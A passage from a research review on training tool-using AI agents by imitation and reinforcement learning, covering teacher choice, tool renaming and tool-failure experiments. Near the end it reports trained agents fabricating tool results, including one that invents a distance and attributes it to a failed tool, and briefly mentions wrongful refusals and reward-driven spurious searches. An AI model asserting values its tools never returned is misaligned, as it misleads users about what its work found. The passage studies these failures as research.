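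$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in A : \exists\, o \in O,\; o \prec a \,\wedge\, \text{align}(o, a)\}|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions in a trajectory and $O$ is the set of inspections. We write $o \prec a$ when inspection $o$ came before action $a$, and $\text{align}(o,a)$ when the two concern the same or directly related paths.

Suppose a trajectory consists of two commands, `cat src/utils.py`, which prints a file, and `sed -i 's/old/new/' src/utils.py`, which edits it. The only action follows an inspection of the same file, so the TOR is 100%. If the first command had been `cat README.md`, the TOR would be 0%, even though the teacher would still have read a file before making the edit.

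The TOR was 2.5% for Opus, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek, which matches the ranking of their 32B students' scores. The match is weak evidence by itself, because an unrelated measure would put four teachers in the same order about once in 24 times, and the team devised the TOR to explain the ranking.

A comparison within one teacher's data gives some further support. From DeepSeek's attempts at the hard tasks, the team selected 1,100 trajectories with many inspections and 1,100 with few, covering the same tasks. The 32B student scored 14.6% with the first set (TOR 14.3%), 11.8% with the second (TOR 11.1%) and 13.8% with a random selection (TOR 13.5%). However, the shortest successful attempts from the earlier test had a higher TOR than any of these, 15.5%, and the student trained on them scored 13.9%, so a difference of a point or two in TOR evidently doesn't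 reliably show which set is better.

The team also used masking to test whether students learn from the inspections themselves. The student still sees the result of a masked inspection but isn't trained to make the inspection. Masking every turn that contained only inspections lowered the 8B student's score from 10.5% to 3.8% and the 32B student's from 20.6% to 13.8%. This also removed about 40% of the turns from the loss, so the drop may be partly due to the students having fewer turns to learn from. The team therefore ran a second test on the 32B student, masking equal numbers of turns in three ways.

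| Turns masked | Turns still counted per trajectory | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 20.6 |
| Untargeted inspections | 6.5 | 19.7 |
| Inspections chosen at random | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Half of the targeted inspections | 6.5 | 17.2 |
| All inspection-only turns | 4.4 | 13.8 |

Masking targeted inspections lowered the score the most of the three, as the explanation predicts. But its score of 17.2% is only 1.9 points below that of random masking, a difference of less than two tasks, and the paper's text gives the score as 17.6%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

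Changing one teacher's behaviour gives better evidence than comparing different teachers. Yang and colleagues had Opus repeat the 8,100 tasks with an instruction to inspect the environment thoroughly before writing or changing anything. Its TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and its 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, most of the way to DeepSeek's 20.6%. The instruction also raised Opus's own success rate on the whole Terminal-Lego collection from 88.7% to 95.4%. Opus became better at both teaching and solving tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had been a worse teacher because it was too strong.

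This also fits the theoretical prediction that teachers that look things up produce better students. A strong model can often guess a file's contents and edit the file without reading it, but a student that copies the edit may not be able to guess as well.

### How far the result reaches

Opus may have had an unusual reason to skip inspections, since it had written the tasks, including the input files, reference solutions and tests. A model can presumably predict its own habits of naming and arranging files easily. With tasks written by people or by another model, Opus might have inspected more often and been a better teacher.

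The harness may also affect the results. Developers often adapt a harness to one model's tendencies, and Terminus-2 avoids favouring any model by offering only a terminal. This makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but a model may behave differently in harnesses with separate tools for reading and editing files. The ranking could change if each teacher used the harness that suits it best, although the students would then have to learn different interfaces.

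All the main comparisons use one benchmark and students from one model family, and the best of these students still failed four tasks in five. The choice of tasks also mattered as much as the choice of teacher. When Yang and colleagues trained the 32B student on about 15,000 DeepSeek trajectories from their own collection, it scored 24.3%. It scored between 17.2% and 19.9% when trained on three samples of the same size from Nemotron-Terminal, another collection recorded with DeepSeek.

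*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a different student and benchmark, and it provides limited evidence about the teacher's effect. It trained a 30B coding model on a teacher's repairs of artificial bugs, then used reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts. The three teachers scored 38.5%, 44.6% and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, and their students scored 31.7%, 31.8% and 31.1%, respectively. The differences between the students' scores are smaller than the variation between repeated tests of one student. The teachers also had little chance to affect these scores, because the first full round of training used only 20 teacher demonstrations.

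### Teachers of written reasoning

Researchers had already seen this puzzle in students that learn from written reasoning without tools. They call it the *capacity gap*, meaning that a student may learn less from a teacher far more capable than itself. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that students with up to 3 billion weights didn't consistently benefit from larger teachers or from long reasoning. Mixing long and short examples, or examples from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than using either kind alone.

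Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated some of those experiments and included the students' scores from before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse. The original comparisons on mathematics therefore mostly showed which teacher did less harm, and a developer would not have used either teacher.

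The same team then chose 15 varied reasoning tasks on which teachers outscored untrained students by more than 30 points on average. They kept every problem that a given teacher solved correctly, whereas the earlier study had kept only problems that both teachers solved. When they compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, training helped consistently on 11 tasks. Eight of these showed signs of a capacity gap, in which the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher but this advantage disappeared for larger students. When they compared a teacher that reasoned briefly with one that reasoned at length, only two of ten tasks showed signs of this gap.

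On the two tasks where the teachers' own scores differed most, the stronger teacher's students did as well as the weaker teacher's or better. Kajitsuka and colleagues traced this mainly to the number of correct solutions, since the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many. When they kept only problems that both teachers had solved, most of the stronger teacher's advantage disappeared. Most of these results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

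Terminal-Lego's matched tasks also remove the stronger teacher's advantage of solving more tasks. This is the right way to compare how useful each teacher's trajectories are for training, but it doesn't show which teacher a developer should use. On Terminal-Lego, the teachers would supply similar numbers of successful trajectories, since Opus solved 88.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek about 84%. On tasks as hard as Terminal-Bench, Opus would supply nearly 1.8 times as many as DeepSeek, and it would be the only source of examples for many of the hardest problems.

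The broadest comparison of teachers found no simple rule for pairing them with students. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on each of 11 teachers' solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and repeated the process three times. DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model, was among the best teachers for a 14B student, which scored 77.1. A 3B student scored 29.6 with DeepSeek-R1 but 34.2 with an 8B teacher.

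Weak teachers did not always produce good students either. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, one of the two weakest teachers, produced the worst student in all five cases. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3, but each of its students did worse than the corresponding student of Magistral-Small, which scored 71.0. The team suspects that the GPT-OSS models reason in a style unfamiliar to these students.

### Matching trajectories to the student

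If the right teacher depends on the student, a developer could let the student help choose the data. Tang and Zhao (2026), in *SmartAD*, do this for tool-using students with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The teacher produces several correct trajectories for each question, and the method keeps the one to which the student already gives the highest probability:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{i} \left[-\log p_\theta(\tau_i)\right]$$

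where $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ are the correct trajectories and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. If three correct trajectories had scores of 140, 95 and 210, the student would train on the second. In the timetable example, it might prefer a plain search followed by an answer to an equally correct route through an elaborate program.

SmartAD also changes the loss, giving more weight to tool calls and final decisions than to the reasoning between them. This is meant to keep a small student from using its limited capacity to imitate the teacher's prose. The method beat all the alternatives Tang and Zhao tried, both on mathematics problems and on questions that need several searches. The result supports fitting data to the student, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing trajectories and how much from reweighting the loss.

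Choosing the most probable trajectory can go too far, because a student has little to learn from text it would have written anyway. Yang, Lai and colleagues found this when they compared teachers by *surprisal*, the average negative log-probability of their tokens under the student before training. Their alternative, the *Rank-Surprisal Ratio* (RSR), divides the average rank of the teacher's tokens by their average surprisal:

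$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k)}$$

The student's most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. If the teacher writes a token that has a probability of 0.1 under the student, and only one other token is more probable, its rank is 2 and its surprisal is 2.3, so the ratio of rank to surprisal is about 0.9. A token with a probability of 0.01 and a rank of 40 has a ratio of about 8.7. A low ratio indicates text that the student wouldn't normally write but whose tokens still rank among its more probable options. The table shows six of the teachers for one 7B student.

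| Teacher | Surprisal | RSR | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

The best teachers have intermediate surprisal and the lowest ratios. Across all five students, the ratio's rank correlation with performance after training averaged 0.86 in strength, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that SmartAD's rule could fail with a more varied set of trajectories. It doesn't directly contradict SmartAD, because Tang and Zhao choose among one teacher's correct attempts at a question, which probably differ less than the work of different teachers. The experiment covers only mathematical reasoning, so the ratio may not work as well when half the text in a trajectory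 comes from tools.

### Too hard, too terse or too unfamiliar

A strong teacher's trajectory can be poor training data for a student. It may include steps the student can't carry out reliably even after training. It may leave out checks that the student needs but the teacher didn't. Or its style may be so far from the student's own that training goes into copying the style.

Terseness is the best-supported explanation for Opus's disadvantage as a teacher in Terminal-Lego, though its trajectories were missing inspections more than words. Asking Opus to inspect first removed most of the disadvantage without changing the model or the tasks. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because the 32B student copied Opus more closely than DeepSeek, with a final training loss of 0.063 against 0.183, but performed worse after training on Opus's trajectories. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's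 data was hard to predict because it contained habits the student lacked.

Hardness isn't a convincing explanation here either. If Opus's methods had been too hard for the students, the 32B student should have coped better than the 8B one, yet the gap between DeepSeek's and Opus's students was about five points at both sizes. Hardness is a more plausible explanation for the very small students trained on written reasoning, and unfamiliarity is more plausible for GPT-OSS's students.

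Adjusting the teacher gradually might separate these effects. *Interpolated teachers* blend two models in varying proportions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that their students usually do best with an intermediate blend. But the teacher's style also changes with the blend, so this result doesn't show which property mattered.

A better experiment would take one strong teacher's successful trajectories and change one property at a time:

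- To test terseness, researchers could insert an inspection before each action and replay the trajectory to obtain real outputs. Reading a file doesn't change it, so the teacher's later actions would still work. A control version would contain equally many inspections of irrelevant files.
- To test unfamiliarity, they could have the student's own base model rewrite the teacher's analysis and plans in its usual style, leaving every command unchanged.
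- To test hardness, they could have the teacher solve the same tasks with simpler methods, then select pairs of trajectories with similar surprisal and similar numbers of inspections.

The team would train students of several sizes on each version, with equal numbers of training tokens and several runs per version. The tasks would be ones the teacher hadn't written. If the trajectories are too terse, adding relevant inspections should help more than adding irrelevant ones. If the prose is too unfamiliar, rewriting it should help even though the commands stay the same. If the methods are too hard, simpler ones should help small students much more than large ones.

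## Experiments that rename the tools

The most direct test for an interface shortcut is to rename a tool without changing what it does. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the tools in 16 environments and found that some students failed almost completely, while others kept most of their gains from training.

### New names for the same tools

PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) changes the names of actions but not the tasks or what the actions do. In one version, each name becomes a synonym, so `search` becomes `find` and `click` becomes `press`. In the other, each name becomes a meaningless symbol such as `z1`. A small program between the model and the environment puts the new names into everything the model reads and translates the model's calls back to the original names before they run. If the model uses an old name, it gets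 an error. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the action's meaning and made the task neither easier nor harder.

In the earlier timetable example, an experiment might rename `search_trains` to `find_departures` or `z1` and still describe it as a tool that lists departures. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the action names are also the verbs in the instructions, so replacing them with symbols produces instructions such as "can z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2". Synonyms are the fairer test in such cases, because symbols also remove information about what the actions do.

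Six of the environments come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, two collections of agent tasks. On AgentBench, the team tested existing students, namely the Agent-FLAN student and three AgentLM models that Zeng and colleagues had trained for *AgentTuning*. For AgentGym, the team trained its own students, four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, on teacher trajectories and tested each one before and after training.

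### Students that keep using the old name

The largest drops were on AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product and clicks on options.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
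| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

With the original tool names, AgentLM-14B beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on a shopping task. When `search` was renamed `query` and `click` was renamed `select`, AgentLM-14B failed almost completely, while GPT-3.5 did slightly better. A developer who compared only the scores with the original names would have picked the wrong model for a shop whose tools have different names.

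The table has no scores for Llama 2, the model all four students started from, so some of the collapse could reflect Llama 2's own difficulty with unfamiliar instructions. GPT-5-mini also failed with symbols, so failing with symbols doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a shortcut from trajectories. The pattern also varied across environments. On AgentBench's database tasks, AgentLM-70B fell from 42.0 to 2.0 with synonyms, but the two smaller AgentLM models did at least as well as before.

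Transcripts from AgentGym show more directly what goes wrong. In one shopping task, the instructions listed `find` and `press` as the valid actions. The student wrote `click[delft]` and got a message that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press`. It then wrote `click[xx-large]` and got the same message. In a household task, another student wrote `go to desk 1`, was told to use `navigate to`, and then wrote `go to drawer 1`.

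Gu and colleagues counted how often models used old tool names after synonyms had replaced them. In SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory, Gemma3-4B did so 13.2 times per task after training, compared with 0.15 times before. Qwen3-8B went from 0.01 to 3.7. The likely reason is poor coverage, since the teacher always had the right names and so never showed how to respond when one stopped working. If the student uses its previous action as a cue for the next, one call with an old name may also lead to more.

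Models can also pick up such habits from data other than trajectories. In AgentGym's database environment, the team changed the label that marks a block of SQL code from `sql` to `query`. Gemma3-4B used the old label 6.9 times per task before training on these trajectories and 0.4 times afterwards. It had presumably picked up the habit from ordinary code, where the `sql` label is common.

### How much of the gain survives

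A fall after renaming doesn't mean that training was useless, since a student can lose points and still be far better than it was before. AgentGym's before-and-after scores make it possible to calculate the share of the gain that survives:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{trained} - \text{untrained, with new names}}{\text{trained} - \text{untrained, with original names}}$$

The paper doesn't report this share, but its tables contain the scores needed to calculate it. On WebShop, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 10.76 to 86.41 with the original names, a gain of 75.65 points. With synonyms and symbols, the average score rose from 13.93 to 82.57, a gain of 68.64 points, or about 91% of the gain with the original names. The next table gives the same calculation for every environment in which training raised Qwen3-8B's score with the original names by at least 5 points.

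| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 | 91% |
| BabyAI (following instructions on a grid) | 46.8 → 79.9 | 64.6 → 81.9 | 52% |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 | 39% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 | none |

For the other three models, too, how well the training transferred to renamed tools depended on the environment. They kept 85% to 93% of their gains on WebShop and 30% to 46% on SciWorld. On ALFWorld, Gemma3-4B kept 1.5 points of a 23-point gain, and the other two did worse with the new names than they had before training.

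On BabyAI, the trained student scored slightly higher with the new names than with the old ones, so there is no sign that it learned a shortcut. Its gain over the untrained model still fell by about half, because the untrained model improved by 18 points when the names changed. Either the new names made those tasks easier or the scores vary a lot between runs, so small differences elsewhere also deserve caution.

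WebShop gives opposite results in the two collections, although both versions have the same two actions. AgentTuning's data has 351 WebShop trajectories and AgentGym's has 3,930, so the additional examples may have taught the AgentGym students what the actions do. Those students also started from much newer models, which may be better at reading instructions. Training Llama 2 on the larger set would help separate these explanations.

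Training also lowered some scores when the tools were not renamed. With the original tools, Qwen3-8B fell from 80 to 16 on Maze, a navigation game, and from 88 to 20 on Wordle, a word-guessing game. It also lost 25 points on weather questions and 15 on film questions. Its score fell in five of the ten environments, even though the training data included trajectories from all ten. Maze and Wordle have only 25 test tasks each, but these drops are too large to be chance. Qwen3-14B solved every task in both games before training and only 32% afterwards. Imitation may have replaced a method that worked with a weaker one.

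### Measuring the preference for old names

A score can fall after renaming because the student insists on old names or because the unfamiliar prompt confuses it in some other way. To measure the preference itself, Gu and colleagues offered both names at once. Each action had its original name and a synonym, the instructions said that the two did the same thing, and the student could use either. *Interface Reliance* (IR) compares how often it used each:

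$$\text{IR} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}\right)^{1/K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $a_k$ is the number of calls in task $k$ that used the original name, and $b_k$ is the number that used the synonym. The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. The team ran every test twice, listing the original name first in one run and second in the other, to cancel out any preference for the name listed first.

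Suppose a student calls `search_trains` three times and `find_departures` never in one task, then calls each once in another. The two ratios are $(3+1)/(0+1) = 4$ and $(1+1)/(1+1) = 1$. IR is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$. An IR of 1 means no preference, and higher values mean the student favours the names from its training. The geometric mean stops a single long task from dominating. For two tasks with ratios of 21 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 10.75 and the geometric mean is 3.2.

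On SciWorld, the four models' values ranged from 0.22 to 0.88 before training and from 2.65 to 7.69 after it. The models had slightly preferred the synonyms, and training reversed that preference. Wordle values stayed close to 1. On AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the value was 15.5 for AgentLM-14B (also labelled AgentLM-13B in the paper) and 9.9 for AgentLM-70B. In that environment, PIPE changes only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that the student writes before its reasoning and its call, so the high values show attachment to a template rather than to the names of household actions.

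The measure also misses the most severe failure, on AgentBench's WebShop, where AgentLM-14B and AgentLM-70B had low IRs of 1.00 and 0.93 even though their scores collapsed after renaming. The models may be able to use the synonyms as long as the familiar names are still present. Alternatively, many tasks may have contained no valid call of either kind, since a task without any counted calls also has a ratio of $(0+1)/(0+1) = 1$. The ratios alone can't show which explanation is right, so a low IR doesn't guarantee that a student will perform well when the old names are removed.

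The preference can change during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentTuning's trajectories for eight passes and tested it after each. On database tasks, its score with original names rose early on while its score with new names fell, and IR rose. With more training, the score with new names recovered and IR fell a little. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks. In a repeat of the experiment on SciWorld with Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B, a large gap between the two scores remained to the end of training. A developer who stops training as soon as the score with original names looks good may therefore choose a version that is especially dependent on familiar names, but training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem.

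### Many tools and few examples

Gu and colleagues suggest that students take shortcuts when they have to learn many tools from few examples of each. SciWorld has 26 action names and 2,120 training trajectories, and ALFWorld has 13 names and 2,420 trajectories. WebShop has only two names and 3,930 trajectories, so a student has more opportunity to learn what each action does. The team recommends providing more examples of each tool, for instance by splitting complicated trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on a single tool.

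This explanation rests on a correlation across environments that differ in many other ways, and some of those environments fit the explanation badly. The weather environment has 19 tools and only 311 trajectories, so it should produce the strongest shortcuts. Yet Qwen3-8B scored 40 with the original names, 45 with synonyms and 40 with symbols, and it never used an old name. AgentBench's WebShop has more trajectories per action than SciWorld, but the students trained on it collapsed.

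The form of the names might also matter. A weather tool has a long name such as `get_current_air_quality_index`, which a student has to copy exactly from the list of tools, and copying still works when the list changes. SciWorld's actions are everyday phrases such as "pick up" and "go to", which a student can write without looking at the list. SciWorld tasks also take about 20 turns on average, compared with five or six for weather questions, so a bad habit has more chances to cause errors. A direct test would keep one environment fixed and vary only the number of tools or the number of trajectories per tool.

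### Varying or hiding names in training

If student models rely on particular tool names because the names never change, developers could vary the names during training. Existing remedies vary different parts of the interface. In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen and colleagues varied the trajectory format by rewriting 90% of the trajectories as ordinary conversation and leaving 10% in the original template. Rewriting alone, without rebalancing the data, produced 3.1 points of the student's 4.5-point gain on T-Eval, though it also nearly doubled the number of training tokens. They also added requests that needed no tool or came with no tools, which reduced the share of plain-text replies that wrongly used the tool-call template from 15.6% to 9.9%.

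Gu and colleagues note that the Agent-FLAN student often lost less from renaming than the AgentLM models did, which they think may be due to this design. This is weak evidence, because the student scored 0 on ALFWorld and 2.5 on knowledge-graph questions with the original names, so those scores had almost no room to fall. An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) applied Agent-FLAN's training recipe to a newer 8B model and tested it on ALFWorld with five small changes to the wording or order of the action descriptions. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each version.

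| Model | Original wording | Average of five rewordings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 21.2 | 17.9–24.6 |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2 | 30.9 | 1.5–52.2 |
| AgentGym | 61.9 | 31.2 | 5.9–49.2 |
| AgentRefine | 44.8 | 49.3 | 44.8–54.5 |

Agent-FLAN changes how a call looks but keeps the actions, so its student unsurprisingly still depended on the actions' wording. AgentRefine's data varies much more. GPT-4o invented a wide range of environments, each with its own tasks and action names, then played both the agent and the environment. The trajectories also include mistakes and repairs, with the mistaken turns masked from the loss.

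AgentRefine's results were stable partly because its student, unlike the other two trained students, never trained on ALFWorld and so had no ALFWorld phrases to memorise. Its advantage on the reworded versions is still impressive, because it beat students that had practised the same household tasks. Fu and colleagues didn't test varied names separately from error correction, so either could be responsible for that advantage.

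Lin, Wen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Robust Function-Calling for On-Device Language Models via Function Masking* and hid the names. In a third of the training examples, they replaced every tool and argument name with a random string and changed the correct call to match. The timetable tool might become `qT7bZkw(Rp93xa, Lm3xVt, d8KsQe)`, and the student would have to read the descriptions to find out which argument is the date. This technique is unrelated to masking tokens from the loss.

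They tested the resulting model, Hammer, on 294 requests from a benchmark called Seal-Tools. When random strings replaced all the names, Hammer's correct answers fell from 228 to 212 (7%). xLAM, a model trained on much the same data but without hidden names, fell from 187 correct answers to 133 (29%). More than half of xLAM's additional errors were refusals, in which it wrongly rejected all the tools as unsuitable for the request.

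Hammer and xLAM started from different base models, so Lin and colleagues also trained the same Qwen models with and without their changes. The changes raised average scores over five benchmarks with ordinary tool names from 74.5 to 76.2 for a 7B student, from 69.0 to 71.4 for a 4B one and from 64.7 to 66.2 for a 1.5B one. These gains can't all be credited to hiding names, because the team also added 7,500 examples in which no tool fitted the request. *ToolPRM* (2025) tests hiding names on its own, in a model that scores possible tool calls while another model writes them. Hiding some of the names during the scoring model's training raised average accuracy from 84.9% to 85.6%.

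Hiding tool names also has drawbacks. As the share of examples with hidden names grew, students improved more slowly on tests from the same source as their training data, although they did better on a different benchmark. The technique can also backfire when descriptions are too short to explain a tool without its name. Hammer's training examples are single requests with their calls, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden names would stop a student from repeating `click` halfway through a long task. A developer could test this without new work from the teacher by changing a name consistently throughout each recorded trajectory.

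### Shortcuts without a teacher

Models can also learn bad reasons for using a tool through reinforcement learning, without teacher trajectories. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model this way on 1,000 questions, half of them factual questions suited to web search and half mathematics problems suited to Python. They added an irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web-index label, to every factual question, then tested whether the same cue would make the model search on mathematics problems.

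Changes in wording often changed how much the model searched. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it searched on 0.9% of questions without the web-index label and 40.1% with it. An instruction to put the answer between special tags, which has no obvious connection with searching, raised the search rate on harder problems by 21.7 points. Rewards for correct answers don't prevent this, because a model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly.

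The shortcut appeared only for search, the tool the model had learned to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. Cues attached to the mathematics problems, such as the header of a Python notebook, caused little or no additional use of Python on factual questions. Attaching the same programming cues to the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. A shortcut therefore seems to need both a tool the model can use well and a cue that plausibly goes with it, and a tool's name is a very plausible cue.

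Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction went with factual questions in training.

| Cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder problems (points) | Extra searches, GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80% and above and almost gone at 70%. In an ordinary trajectory collection, a tool has the same name in all of its examples. Hiding the name in a third of them, as Lin and colleagues did, would reduce that to 67%. This is close to the threshold, but that may be a coincidence, since the threshold results come from one cue, a single training run at each level, and reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

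Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by changing the reward. A second model labelled each tool call as necessary or unnecessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the student's reward by half the amount given for a correct answer. Searches on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

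## Experiments that change how the tools behave, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Renaming a tool doesn't change its behaviour, but real tools also stop working, return unexpected results or start to need different inputs, and a student model then has to change its plan. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in a setting they call OpenAgent. They trained one copy of a model by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, using a similar amount of computation for each, and then altered the tools.

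### Twelve tools and a flawless teacher

The tools search a database of places in Beijing, with random strings in place of the real names and phone numbers so that no model could answer from memory. The main lookups run in one direction, from name to coordinates, from coordinates to phone number, and from phone number back to name. A student that has a phone number and needs coordinates must therefore find the name first. Other tools calculate the distance between two points or a discounted ticket price. A task takes one to six calls.

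A program, rather than a frontier model, generated the demonstrations. It picked a starting fact and a target and worked out the chain of calls between them. An unnamed language model then put the chain into natural language. The 6,050 training examples contain only successful calls, whereas a frontier model's trajectories usually include some failed calls and repairs, even after filtering. Imitation may therefore look worse here than it would with a real agent's trajectories.

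Both students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The RL student made eight attempts at each question, with 80% of the reward given for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format. When one of its calls failed, it received a basic error code, so it could learn from errors that were absent from the imitation student's training. Differences between the two students may therefore come from the errors covered in training as well as from the training method.

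### Five changes to the tools

On 880 ordinary test questions, the untrained model answered 29.3% correctly, the imitation student 82.3% and the RL student 91.4%. Lv and colleagues then changed the tools in many ways, including these:

- **Forbidden tool.** The familiar `get_adult_cost_by_name` stays in the list, but its new description limits it to service fees and rules out ticket prices. A tool with an unfamiliar name now gives the prices.
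- **Redirected call.** The familiar tool returns an error message that names its replacement.
- **Empty result.** The familiar tool returns nothing, with no warning, although another tool in the list would work.
- **Changed rule.** The price tool used to return half the original price. According to its new description, it returns a tenth.
- **Reversed dependencies.** A name now leads to a phone number instead of coordinates, and the other lookups reverse in the same way.

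The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. The first four changes affect the adult-price tool. The last two columns compare each student's gain over the untrained model before and after the change, using the same calculation as for renamed tools earlier.

| Change | Untrained | Imitation | RL | Gain kept, imitation | Gain kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 | – | – |
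| Forbidden tool | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 | 38% | 71% |
| Redirected call | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 | 48% | 105% |
| Empty result | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 52% | 51% |
| Changed rule | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 | 77% | 104% |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 | 37% | 38% |

The imitation student beat the untrained model under each of these changes, so some of what it had learned still applied. But it did much worse than the RL student when a message or description explained what had changed. In one transcript, the distance tool returned an error because it now required `mode=3` instead of `mode=2`. The RL student repeated the call with the new value, but the imitation student invented a meaning for mode 3 and looked up a place name it didn't need.

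The imitation student could also state a new rule and fail to apply it. When asked for the original price of a ticket, it correctly wrote that the tool now returned a tenth of the price, but then calculated 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. Dividing 18.8 by 0.2, the discount factor it had learned for children's tickets, gives 94.

The RL student's advantage mostly disappeared when the tool returned nothing. These scores cover all 880 questions, including those that never need the price tool. Price questions make up about a third of the collection, so falls of 37 and 41 points suggest that both students failed on nearly all of them. Both students also lost more than half their accuracy when the dependencies were reversed. In the transcripts, they often kept to the old order, although the new descriptions stated the new one. RL had apparently taught the student to follow a correction, but not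 to work out a new sequence of calls from the descriptions.

In another test, the team kept the structure of the tasks but moved them from places in a city to medical facilities, with new tool names and questions. The RL student still scored 87.8%, while the imitation student fell to 59.2%. Small format changes, such as renaming `args` to `arguments`, hardly affected either student.

Lv and colleagues tested whether the sandbox had produced these patterns by replacing the distance tool with a commercial service that calculates real driving distances and retraining both students. The results followed the same trends, though the other eleven tools remained artificial.

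### Tasks that can't be done

In the fatal-error test, a tool the student needs returns an error and no other tool in the list can replace it. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of cases, but after imitation training the rate fell to 0.2%. Students in two of the collections described earlier also became worse at recognising impossible tasks or missing tools.

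After the distance tool returned an error, the imitation student reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres and attributed it to the tool. The RL student noted that the tool was unavailable, then answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. On other occasions it correctly refused to answer. Lv and colleagues think the reward explains why it sometimes guessed, because every training question had an answer and the student received no reward for reporting that it couldn't find one.

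Other work has found similar behaviour. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes agents that assert values their tools never returned. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents keep querying a source after judging it useless. The RL student showed a similar gap between judgement and action. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) finds that the wording of a search tool's refusal determines whether agents abstain, so a more explicit message than "The tool is not available" might have led the same students to refuse more often.

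### Adding disturbances to the demonstrations

Lv and colleagues' remedy, *Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning* (PAFT), leaves the imitation loss unchanged and alters the data. It replaces about 30% of the clean examples with disturbed versions of three kinds:

1. **Unexpected feedback.** A correct call returns a message that the tool or a value is out of date, and the demonstration continues with a corrected call.
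2. **Unsolvable tasks.** A call returns a fatal error, and the demonstration ends with an explicit refusal.
3. **Varied wording.** A language model rewrites tool names and descriptions with synonyms and small additions.

On the forbidden price tool, the student trained by ordinary imitation lost 50.4% of its usual accuracy, falling from 82.3% to 40.8%. With PAFT, the student lost only 4.1%. The share of impossible tasks the student refused rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The team also trained students with one kind of disturbance at a time.

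| Disturbances in training | Accuracy lost, forbidden tool | Accuracy lost, redirected call | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
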